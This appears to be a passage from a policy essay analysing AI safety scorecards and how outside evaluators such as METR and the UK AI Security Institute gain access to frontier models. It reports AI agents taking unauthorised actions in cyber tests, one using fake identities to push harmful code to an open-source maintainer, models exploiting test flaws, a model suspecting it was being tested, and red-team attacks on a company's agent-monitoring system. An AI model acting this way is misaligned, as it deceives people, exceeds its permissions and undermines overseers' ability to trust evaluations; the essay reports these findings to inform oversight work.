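The institute's staff collect the evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. (The benchmarks, which include HELM Safety, have validity problems of their own.) Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade for each domain they cover. They don't grade individual indicators, and the institute sets no weights within a domain. If Larkfield had an excellent whistleblowing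 policy and a board with no power over safety, one reviewer could reasonably give it a B for governance and another a D.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The order matters because not every reviewer grades every domain. Suppose seven reviewers give Larkfield a B (3.0) for information sharing and three give it a D (1.0) for existential safety. Averaging by domain gives 2.0, a C. Pooling all ten grades would give 2.4, a C+, because more reviewers graded the domain in which Larkfield scored higher.

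Because the domains are weighted equally, an indicator counts for more when its domain has fewer indicators, assuming reviewers weight the indicators within each domain evenly. Each governance indicator then makes up 1/24 of the total, and each information-sharing indicator makes up 1/60.

### Who gets a grade, and on whose word

The institute chooses companies partly by their rank on Arena, a leaderboard of model capability, so a company with poor safety practices can go ungraded if its model is mediocre. This is defensible if danger grows with capability. The institute also considers continued investment and wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company, came last, which the institute contrasts with Europe's strict regulation, but one company is weak evidence about a whole continent.

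Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit on that indicator and the chance to supply evidence for others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and they hold the top five places. This is probably both because safer companies are more willing to answer and because answering raises the grade.

Answering the survey has a small direct effect on a company's overall score, but it can change its letter grade. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on survey engagement would add 4.0/60, or about 0.07, to the overall score. xAI did not answer the survey and received an F with a score of 0.65, and an extra 0.07 would have raised its grade to a D-.

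The institute doesn't verify what companies tell it. It says it must assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It also avoids some subjects, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies disclose so little about them. A grade therefore depends heavily on what a company has written down. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned business readers that the scores are not certifications of how safely any model performs in use.

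Reporters, courts and former employees provide a partial check on companies' written policies. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This check works only when someone has already exposed a problem. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on governance, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. A lack of reports could mean that a company is well run or that nobody has examined it.

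### The arithmetic of a C+

The published letters don't average to the published scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current Harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) |
| Safety Frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) |
| Existential Safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Governance and Accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Information Sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) |
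| Average of the six letters | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 |

All nine companies have a published overall score above the average of their letter grades. This results from the grading method rather than a mistake. The institute calculates the overall score from the reviewers' averages before converting those averages to letters, and it appears to round down in the conversion. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet it gets a C+. A domain average of 2.6 would likewise become a C+ and lose 0.3.

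Letter grades with hard cutoffs exaggerate small changes. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 2.31, a C+. This summer its score fell by 0.03, which left it 0.02 short of the cutoff and lowered its grade to a C. The summer report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text, which seems to be a mistake. Google DeepMind kept its C by 0.01, and Meta reached a D+ by 0.02.

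If five reviewers graded each domain, each company would have 30 grades, and raising one of them by one step, such as from a C to a C+, would add 0.01 to the overall score. Two slightly higher grades would then have kept OpenAI at a C+.

The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms this summer, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. A drop of 0.18 in a single domain lowers the overall score by 0.03, so the new indicators could easily explain OpenAI's lower score even if its conduct didn't change.

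The order of the top four companies is much more robust than their letter grades. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, and OpenAI leads Risk Assessment by a margin too small to change the letter grade. OpenAI's grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in every domain, and Google DeepMind's is at least as good as Meta's. Almost any weighting of the domains would therefore leave these four in the same order. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, which I think is too small to make their order meaningful.

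### Expert judgement and checklists

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, leaves its graders far less discretion. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, on what a company discloses about its main model. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two researchers separately scored each of 13 companies on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement a little over half the time, so the agreement is good, but the indicators still leave some room for interpretation. Each company then had a week to respond to its initial scores, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised the average score by almost ten points.

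Readers can trace a missing point to a missing disclosure, which they can't do with a letter grade such as a C+. But the index counts every disclosure equally. All 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use, while only four earned the point for evaluating risks before release and reporting the results at launch. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, shows that it is unusually open about how it builds and sells its models. The score is not evidence that the models are safe, since a company could in principle score well by describing poor practices candidly.

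SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework, it gives a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

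A company that copied the best practice of any peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This figure is useful for soft governance because a company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The gap was widest in risk governance, where combining the best practices would score 75% against a median of 20%. Much of risk governance involves ordinary corporate measures, such as a senior risk officer or an internal audit, that need no scientific breakthrough.

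SaferAI's scores measure what companies have promised in writing. Stelling and colleagues note that the companies' documents may not reflect what they actually do, and that the scores depend more on whether commitments exist than on their quality.

The Future of Life Institute's own panel assigns its grades, but for the Safety Frameworks domain it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic first is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide. Their scores still differ sharply, with SaferAI giving Anthropic 34% in December 2025 and the institute's panel giving it a B- the following July. Anthropic revised its framework between the two assessments, but the difference in standards probably explains more of the gap. SaferAI compares companies with mature high-risk industries, and a framework that meets 34% of that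 standard can still look respectable to a reviewer who has just read the other companies' frameworks.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in late 2024, covered six companies. The highest scores have changed very little in the three editions since then, including the summer 2025 edition.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
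|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The average score for these five companies rose from 1.76 to 1.87, then fell to 1.78. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made gains in the second half of 2025 and have roughly held them. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and expanding its bug bounty program to cover catastrophic risks. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors, as well as "gaping holes" in its risk assessments.

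The number of companies answering the survey hasn't grown. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered in the winter, and five of nine answered in the summer. xAI answered in the winter but not in the summer, so at least one of the summer's five had not answered in the winter. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also didn't answer in the summer.

The scores barely reflect the most important change over this period. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some commitment to pause if their models became too dangerous, and by the summer of 2026 all four had weakened or dropped it. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as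 capabilities grow* (2026) presents these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

If each company will pause only when its rivals do, all of them can keep their promises without ever pausing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

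Yet all four companies got a higher grade for Safety Frameworks than a year earlier. Anthropic went from a C to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C and Meta from a D+ to a C-. Their frameworks had added more threat modelling and wider coverage, and reviewers were free to decide how much that should offset a withdrawn commitment. But a reader who looked only at the grades would conclude that the frameworks had become stronger, while one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A scorecard could avoid this by listing withdrawn commitments separately from the grade. Stelling and colleagues similarly complain that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

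### Why the transparency average fell

The Transparency Index's average has changed much more, from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The paper's abstract and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both give the last figure as 40, although it rounds to 41. The researchers changed both the companies and the questions between 2024 and 2025, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became less open.

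| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 37 (10 companies) | 58 (14 companies) | 41 (13 companies) |
| The six companies in every edition | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average score fell about six points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in which companies were graded. The five companies that left had averaged just over 60 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

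Harder questions may explain much of the remaining six points. The researchers left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and added 55. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they deliberately made several of them harder to meet. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying its model could do "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

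Who wrote the reports also matters. All nine companies prepared their own in 2024, but the researchers had to compile Anthropic's and Mistral's from public sources in 2025. Companies can include unpublished information in their own reports, and across the 2025 edition the self-prepared reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those the researchers compiled. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only about two points on average, but some individual scores changed much more, with IBM up 31 and Meta down 29.

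The researchers name these causes but don't estimate how much each contributed. Changed indicators could account for the whole six-point fall among the nine companies, or could even hide an improvement. Scoring a few companies' 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators would largely settle how much the changed indicators affected the scores.

Some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These examples are good evidence that some companies now withhold information they used to publish, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

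### Have the scorecards changed anything?

The clearest sign of influence is the rise in the Transparency Index's scores in 2024. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Companies published much of this because the researchers had asked for it, so the index changed what the public could learn. However, nobody has shown that the disclosures made a model safer.

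The effect also seems to depend on companies' goodwill. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and seven in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

The trend in AI Safety Index scores is weak evidence for or against the index's influence on companies. The index covers every leading developer, so there is no ungraded group to compare them with. Meta's improvement might be a response to poor grades, but it also followed a change of leadership, and the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. If scores stay flat, the index may still have helped, because companies might have done worse without it. Reviewers may also expect stronger safeguards as models become more capable, so a company might have to improve just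 to keep its grade.

The trends show that the pressure from scorecards has some limits, since bad grades alone evidently don't get every company to improve. Four companies retreated from their pause commitments although they could expect the next edition to criticise them for it. xAI came last with 0 out of 5 in SaferAI's first ratings, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, and has since fallen to an F in the AI Safety Index.

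The Transparency Index gives some indication of which companies respond to being graded. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, against 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business buyers take on some of a model's risks, so they have reason to ask about them. The index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Both patterns are only suggestive because each group contains so few companies. If they hold, publicity would be better at getting well-known companies with low scores to improve than at getting the top scorers to improve further.

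### A grader that campaigns

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation, so its grades are open to the objection that they are advocacy presented as measurement. When the institute released the winter grades, its president, Max Tegmark, complained in remarks quoted by The American Bazaar that AI companies were less regulated than restaurants and were lobbying against binding standards. One indicator in the index covers companies' positions on safety legislation, and another records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that thinks such a ban is unwise would lose credit for that opinion, regardless of its safety practices.

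The institute's staff gather the evidence, but the outside panel assigns every grade. The institute says it chose the panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It applies the same search rules to every company and publishes the evidence the panel saw. It also concedes that panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

This partly answers the objection. The institute can't simply mark down a company it dislikes, but it does choose the indicators and the judges. Several panellists have public positions, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. People who worry about AI risk are also the most likely to have studied it, so it would be hard to find a panel of experts with no views on the subject.

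The two contested indicators probably matter less than the objection implies. With equal weights, they make up 2/60 of the overall score, so going from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13. That would change several companies' letter grades, including OpenAI's, but none of the top four places, where the smallest gap between scores is 0.27. General harshness among the reviewers would be harder to detect, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Publishing those grades without names would let readers see whether a C reflects broad agreement or one harsh reviewer. To recalculate the scores without the indicators they consider political, readers would also need the grades for each indicator.

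## How outside evaluators get access to AI models

Scorecards rely mostly on what companies choose to publish, and once a closed model is released, outside evaluators can test only the public version. To learn more, they need the developer to provide further access, such as an early copy of the model, a version without filters, internal records or time with staff. This access usually comes with conditions that let the developer limit what evaluators see or publish.

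### Testing the public product

The simplest way for evaluators to get access is to sign up as ordinary customers, without any agreement with the developer. Anyone can open an account with Larkfield, send Heron 1,000 harmful requests and publish the refusal rate. Larkfield can't delay or edit the report, and the result describes the product that customers use.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what advanced models can do with little human help, works both with and without developers. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists since 2023, 12 were partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three involved no company, and all covered Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen) whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders have nearly full technical access to an open-weight model without asking the developer.

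Outside evaluators of a closed model see only its replies. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model could do without them, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too little data for reliable statistics. If evaluators find a dangerous capability in a released product, the public already has access to it.

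Outsiders also can't be sure that the product responds to them as well as it could. In June 2026, critics objected to undisclosed limits on how much Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research, and Anthropic soon backed down, according to *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026). If Heron gives a poor answer about training AI models, an evaluator can't tell whether Heron lacks the knowledge or Larkfield has restricted it. If Larkfield has restricted it, a test of whether Heron could speed up AI research would understate the danger. Public complaint evidently worked against the limits on Claude Fable 5, but people can only complain about a limit if they know it exists.

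Testing without permission also carries a legal risk. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer a model. Serious safety tests involve roughly these activities, and a developer can close the account of anyone who tries them. In March 2024, several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

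Progress since then has been uneven. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this kind of research from the law on bypassing digital locks. Charnock and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring companies that sign it to give outside evaluators the versions of their released models with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning. This probably helps established evaluators much more than it helps a student with an ordinary account.

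### Testing before release

*Pre-release access* is permission to test a model before the public can use it. It is especially useful because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Charnock and colleagues describe this access in terms of what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has to test it.

With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends requests to the model and reads its replies. This can still be much more access than the public gets, because the developer may switch off the filters, show the model's reasoning or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. If the public version of Heron declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, evaluators can use the helpful-only version to test whether the model can do so.

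Reading replies is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a request once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sends the request 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the public sent a million such requests a day, they would get the dangerous answer about 100 times a day.

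*Grey-box* access gives a partial view of the model's workings, including the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of one piece, given the request and all the pieces before it. The tester can feed in the dangerous answer, multiply the probabilities and get one in 10,000 without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers that the tester thinks to check, and Heron could phrase the same secret in many ways. Grey-box access can also include *fine-tuning*, or further training on the tester's own data, which sometimes brings out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal.

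*White-box* access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal computations. Charnock and colleagues expect it to give the most accurate results, partly because it may expose a model that is deliberately underperforming. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

They combine the three dimensions into access levels, which they match to the standards in the European code.

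| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, reasoning and the option to turn off filters | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics left out of its training | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, probabilities and the filters' responses | Substantial, such as the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
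| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and safety training data | More than 20 business days | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could offer AL2 now. They worked from public descriptions of access, so some evaluators may already have deeper access under private arrangements.

Evaluators often get less than AL1, even though it looks like an easy minimum. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the code. A week is enough to run ready-made tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Such a short period also makes everything else the developer provides less useful, because evaluators don't have time to study the documents or use the deeper tools. Larkfield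 could therefore offer access that seems generous and still get a shallow test by offering it late.

Longer tests require support from the developer's staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during the test that the public gets a different version from the one the evaluator examined.

### Access to documents and staff

Testing a model can't answer some questions, such as how quickly a company's research is speeding up or whether its staff would notice an AI agent misbehaving. METR's work with Anthropic is the most fully described case of an evaluator going beyond model testing to examine the company.

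In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a similar review in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That month, METR also reported in its *Updates* that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

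The largest exercise, METR's study of Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

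In September, Anthropic publicly committed to stronger outside assessment. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR can also publish its own assessments of safety incidents at Anthropic. It had wanted something like this since the summer, when, according to The Decoder, it urged that independent researchers investigate the most serious cases of AI agents misbehaving, or at least review the investigations.

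Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version, is the clearest example of why seeing internal documents is valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

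Both versions are defensible, but they leave very different impressions. A reader of the public version could reasonably assume a figure of 1.4. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Benchmarking the models could not have revealed the difference between the two documents.

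### How far a reader can rely on the result

Access levels describe what the evaluator may examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
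- **AAL-2** draws on more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, monitoring would be continuous and the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

An evaluation can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an evaluator with white-box access to Heron could reach very accurate conclusions about it and still know nothing about a more dangerous model that Larkfield uses only internally.

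METR's autumn assessment seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because it covered the company's operations and drew on a lot of non-public evidence. It fell far short of AAL-4. An evaluator with a company laptop can look for documents that nobody offered, which makes hiding things harder, but two and a half people can't read everything a large company writes. METR also depended on Anthropic for the data behind its main estimates.

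### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator who has seen confidential material normally has to let the developer review the report before publication. The terms of that review determine how much of what the evaluator learned reaches anyone else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an unusually clear account of what METR could publish. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

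The terms Anthropic announced in October sound narrower. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the assessment began in August under older terms. METR's next report should help show how narrow the new categories are in practice.

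In the November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can examine some of the benchmark evidence. Anthropic's own capability index gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when analysed in other ways, and fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Because the range is so wide, much of METR's conclusion depends on its judgement of evidence that nobody outside the two organisations can inspect.

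Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the redacted material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

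Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but doesn't prevent a company from showing it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. This seems right, because Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors and it has already trusted one outside body with the material. The remaining objection is that a parliamentary committee might leak it, which is a reason to try to agree on secure handling before refusing altogether.

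METR used different terms when it worked with several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and METR made minor edits in response.

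Few other evaluators have described their terms in this much detail. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. If the university's report on Heron doesn't mention redactions, a reader can't tell whether Larkfield removed nothing or the contract forbade the university to mention what Larkfield removed. With a standard statement of the kind METR publishes, readers would know which, and adding one would take almost no effort.

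### Why developers limit access

Security is probably the developers' best reason for limiting evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learns how to defeat them, and that notes on this would be valuable to an attacker. Even a list of a model's output probabilities can help an outsider work out its size and architecture. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

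Attackers also target evaluators, and METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Smaller evaluators with less money would presumably be easier to steal from.

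Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries have long managed similar risks. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators use a controlled connection, issue accounts that expire, log what each person opens, or have the most sensitive work done on site. These measures take staff time, which a company rushing to release a model may not want to spare, but the measures weaken the case for refusing access outright, at least for AL2.

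Developers also complain that outsiders design tests badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that an AI agent's performance depends partly on its *harness*, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and the chance to retry. A weak harness can make a capable model look harmless. The number of attempts and the computing budget also matter. In one cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still rising at the highest budget tested.

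Evaluations can also overestimate what a model can do. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to state exactly what their test is meant to establish, which harness and budget they used, and how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and faulty questions.

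Giving evaluators access to a model's reasoning can reveal evidence that its answers don't. When Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, the model answered correctly and appeared honest. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI had shared the reasoning, as it has done with METR and Apollo since GPT-5. A developer that withholds such records and then criticises an outside evaluator's methods is partly responsible for their weaknesses.

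OpenAI's advice to evaluators can work for or against its own interests. It asks them to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. A stronger setup makes the model look more dangerous in a test for dangerous abilities, which hurts the company's image, but it makes OpenAI's product look better in a comparison of coding products. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a weakness in safeguards, and a developer clearly benefits if evaluators set the budget too low. FAR.AI mostly avoids this dispute by publishing the estimated cost of an attack, which lets readers judge who could afford it.

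### When a developer says no

A developer that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time, even without a contract clause that allows this. The ability to refuse probably affects the developer's relationship with evaluators more than any contract clause does.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The two had worked together closely, and a year earlier Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, unpublished configurations and details of its safeguards. It had also changed its defences in response to their findings.

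One possible explanation is that Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations, because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. But the institute was able to test the previous model, Mythos 5, under the same restriction.

Another possibility is an incident a few weeks earlier. Across 122 cyber test runs, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

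A pause after such an incident might be ordinary caution, but it might also suit Anthropic to keep its next model away from a tester that had just embarrassed it. Neither side has explained the decision, and the timing alone can't establish the reason. Anthropic still allowed some outside testing, since METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but it was choosing which outsiders tested which models.

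Whatever the motive for the refusal, the institute could not look for problems while Anthropic could still fix them before launch. Even as a government body with years of experience, it had no evident way to insist on access. The public learned of the refusal only because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper. If nobody leaks a refusal, the only sign of it is a missing evaluation, which readers will rarely notice.

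### Trust and caution

Working with the same company repeatedly could make evaluators better at their work, because they learn how the company operates and the company learns that they can keep secrets. It could also make them reluctant to do anything that might lose them future access. METR's record contains evidence of both effects.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey's small size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It published its original review alongside the updated one, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic responded. Three months later, METR staff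 were working inside the company. METR evidently kept its access after criticising Anthropic publicly, but it had agreed with the company's main conclusion, and nobody has yet seen what would happen if it disagreed.

Evaluation methods have also spread between companies. In March, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. It later carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, announced in October, with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

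METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. METR contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also offered companies a "silent exit", which presumably let them withdraw without a public announcement.

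Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normal editing, but an evaluator with a relationship to protect may cut unflattering claims more readily than flattering ones. Its report can then favour the company even if every sentence is true. METR stands by its claims, and its openness about this pressure lets readers make some allowance for it. Evaluators who don't mention such pressures may well face them too.

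Letting companies withdraw silently could distort the published results more. If six companies joined an exercise and two left after reading bad private reports about themselves, the public would see results for the other four and have no way to know that the worst two were missing. METR may have needed to offer a silent exit to get four competing companies to take part in a first attempt. If the exercise becomes routine, publishing at least the number of companies that withdrew would remove much of the distortion without naming anyone.

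METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This is understandable, because a company is less likely to open its records if it could come last in a public ranking. But comparisons let customers choose between models and let journalists report that a company is behind. FAR.AI's leaderboard gave a price for breaking each model, so readers needed no expertise to see which company had work to do. Although METR learned far more about its four companies, it gave the public much less information to use in pressuring any one of them.

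## Who pays evaluators and what makes them independent

METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but the work still needed funding. Tech Policy Press calls the current funding "brittle and unsustainable" because many evaluators are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they test. Other funding sources have drawbacks too, since most people willing to pay for AI testing care how it turns out.

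### Where the money comes from

Suppose the university that tested Heron wants to repeat the exercise next year and needs £500,000.

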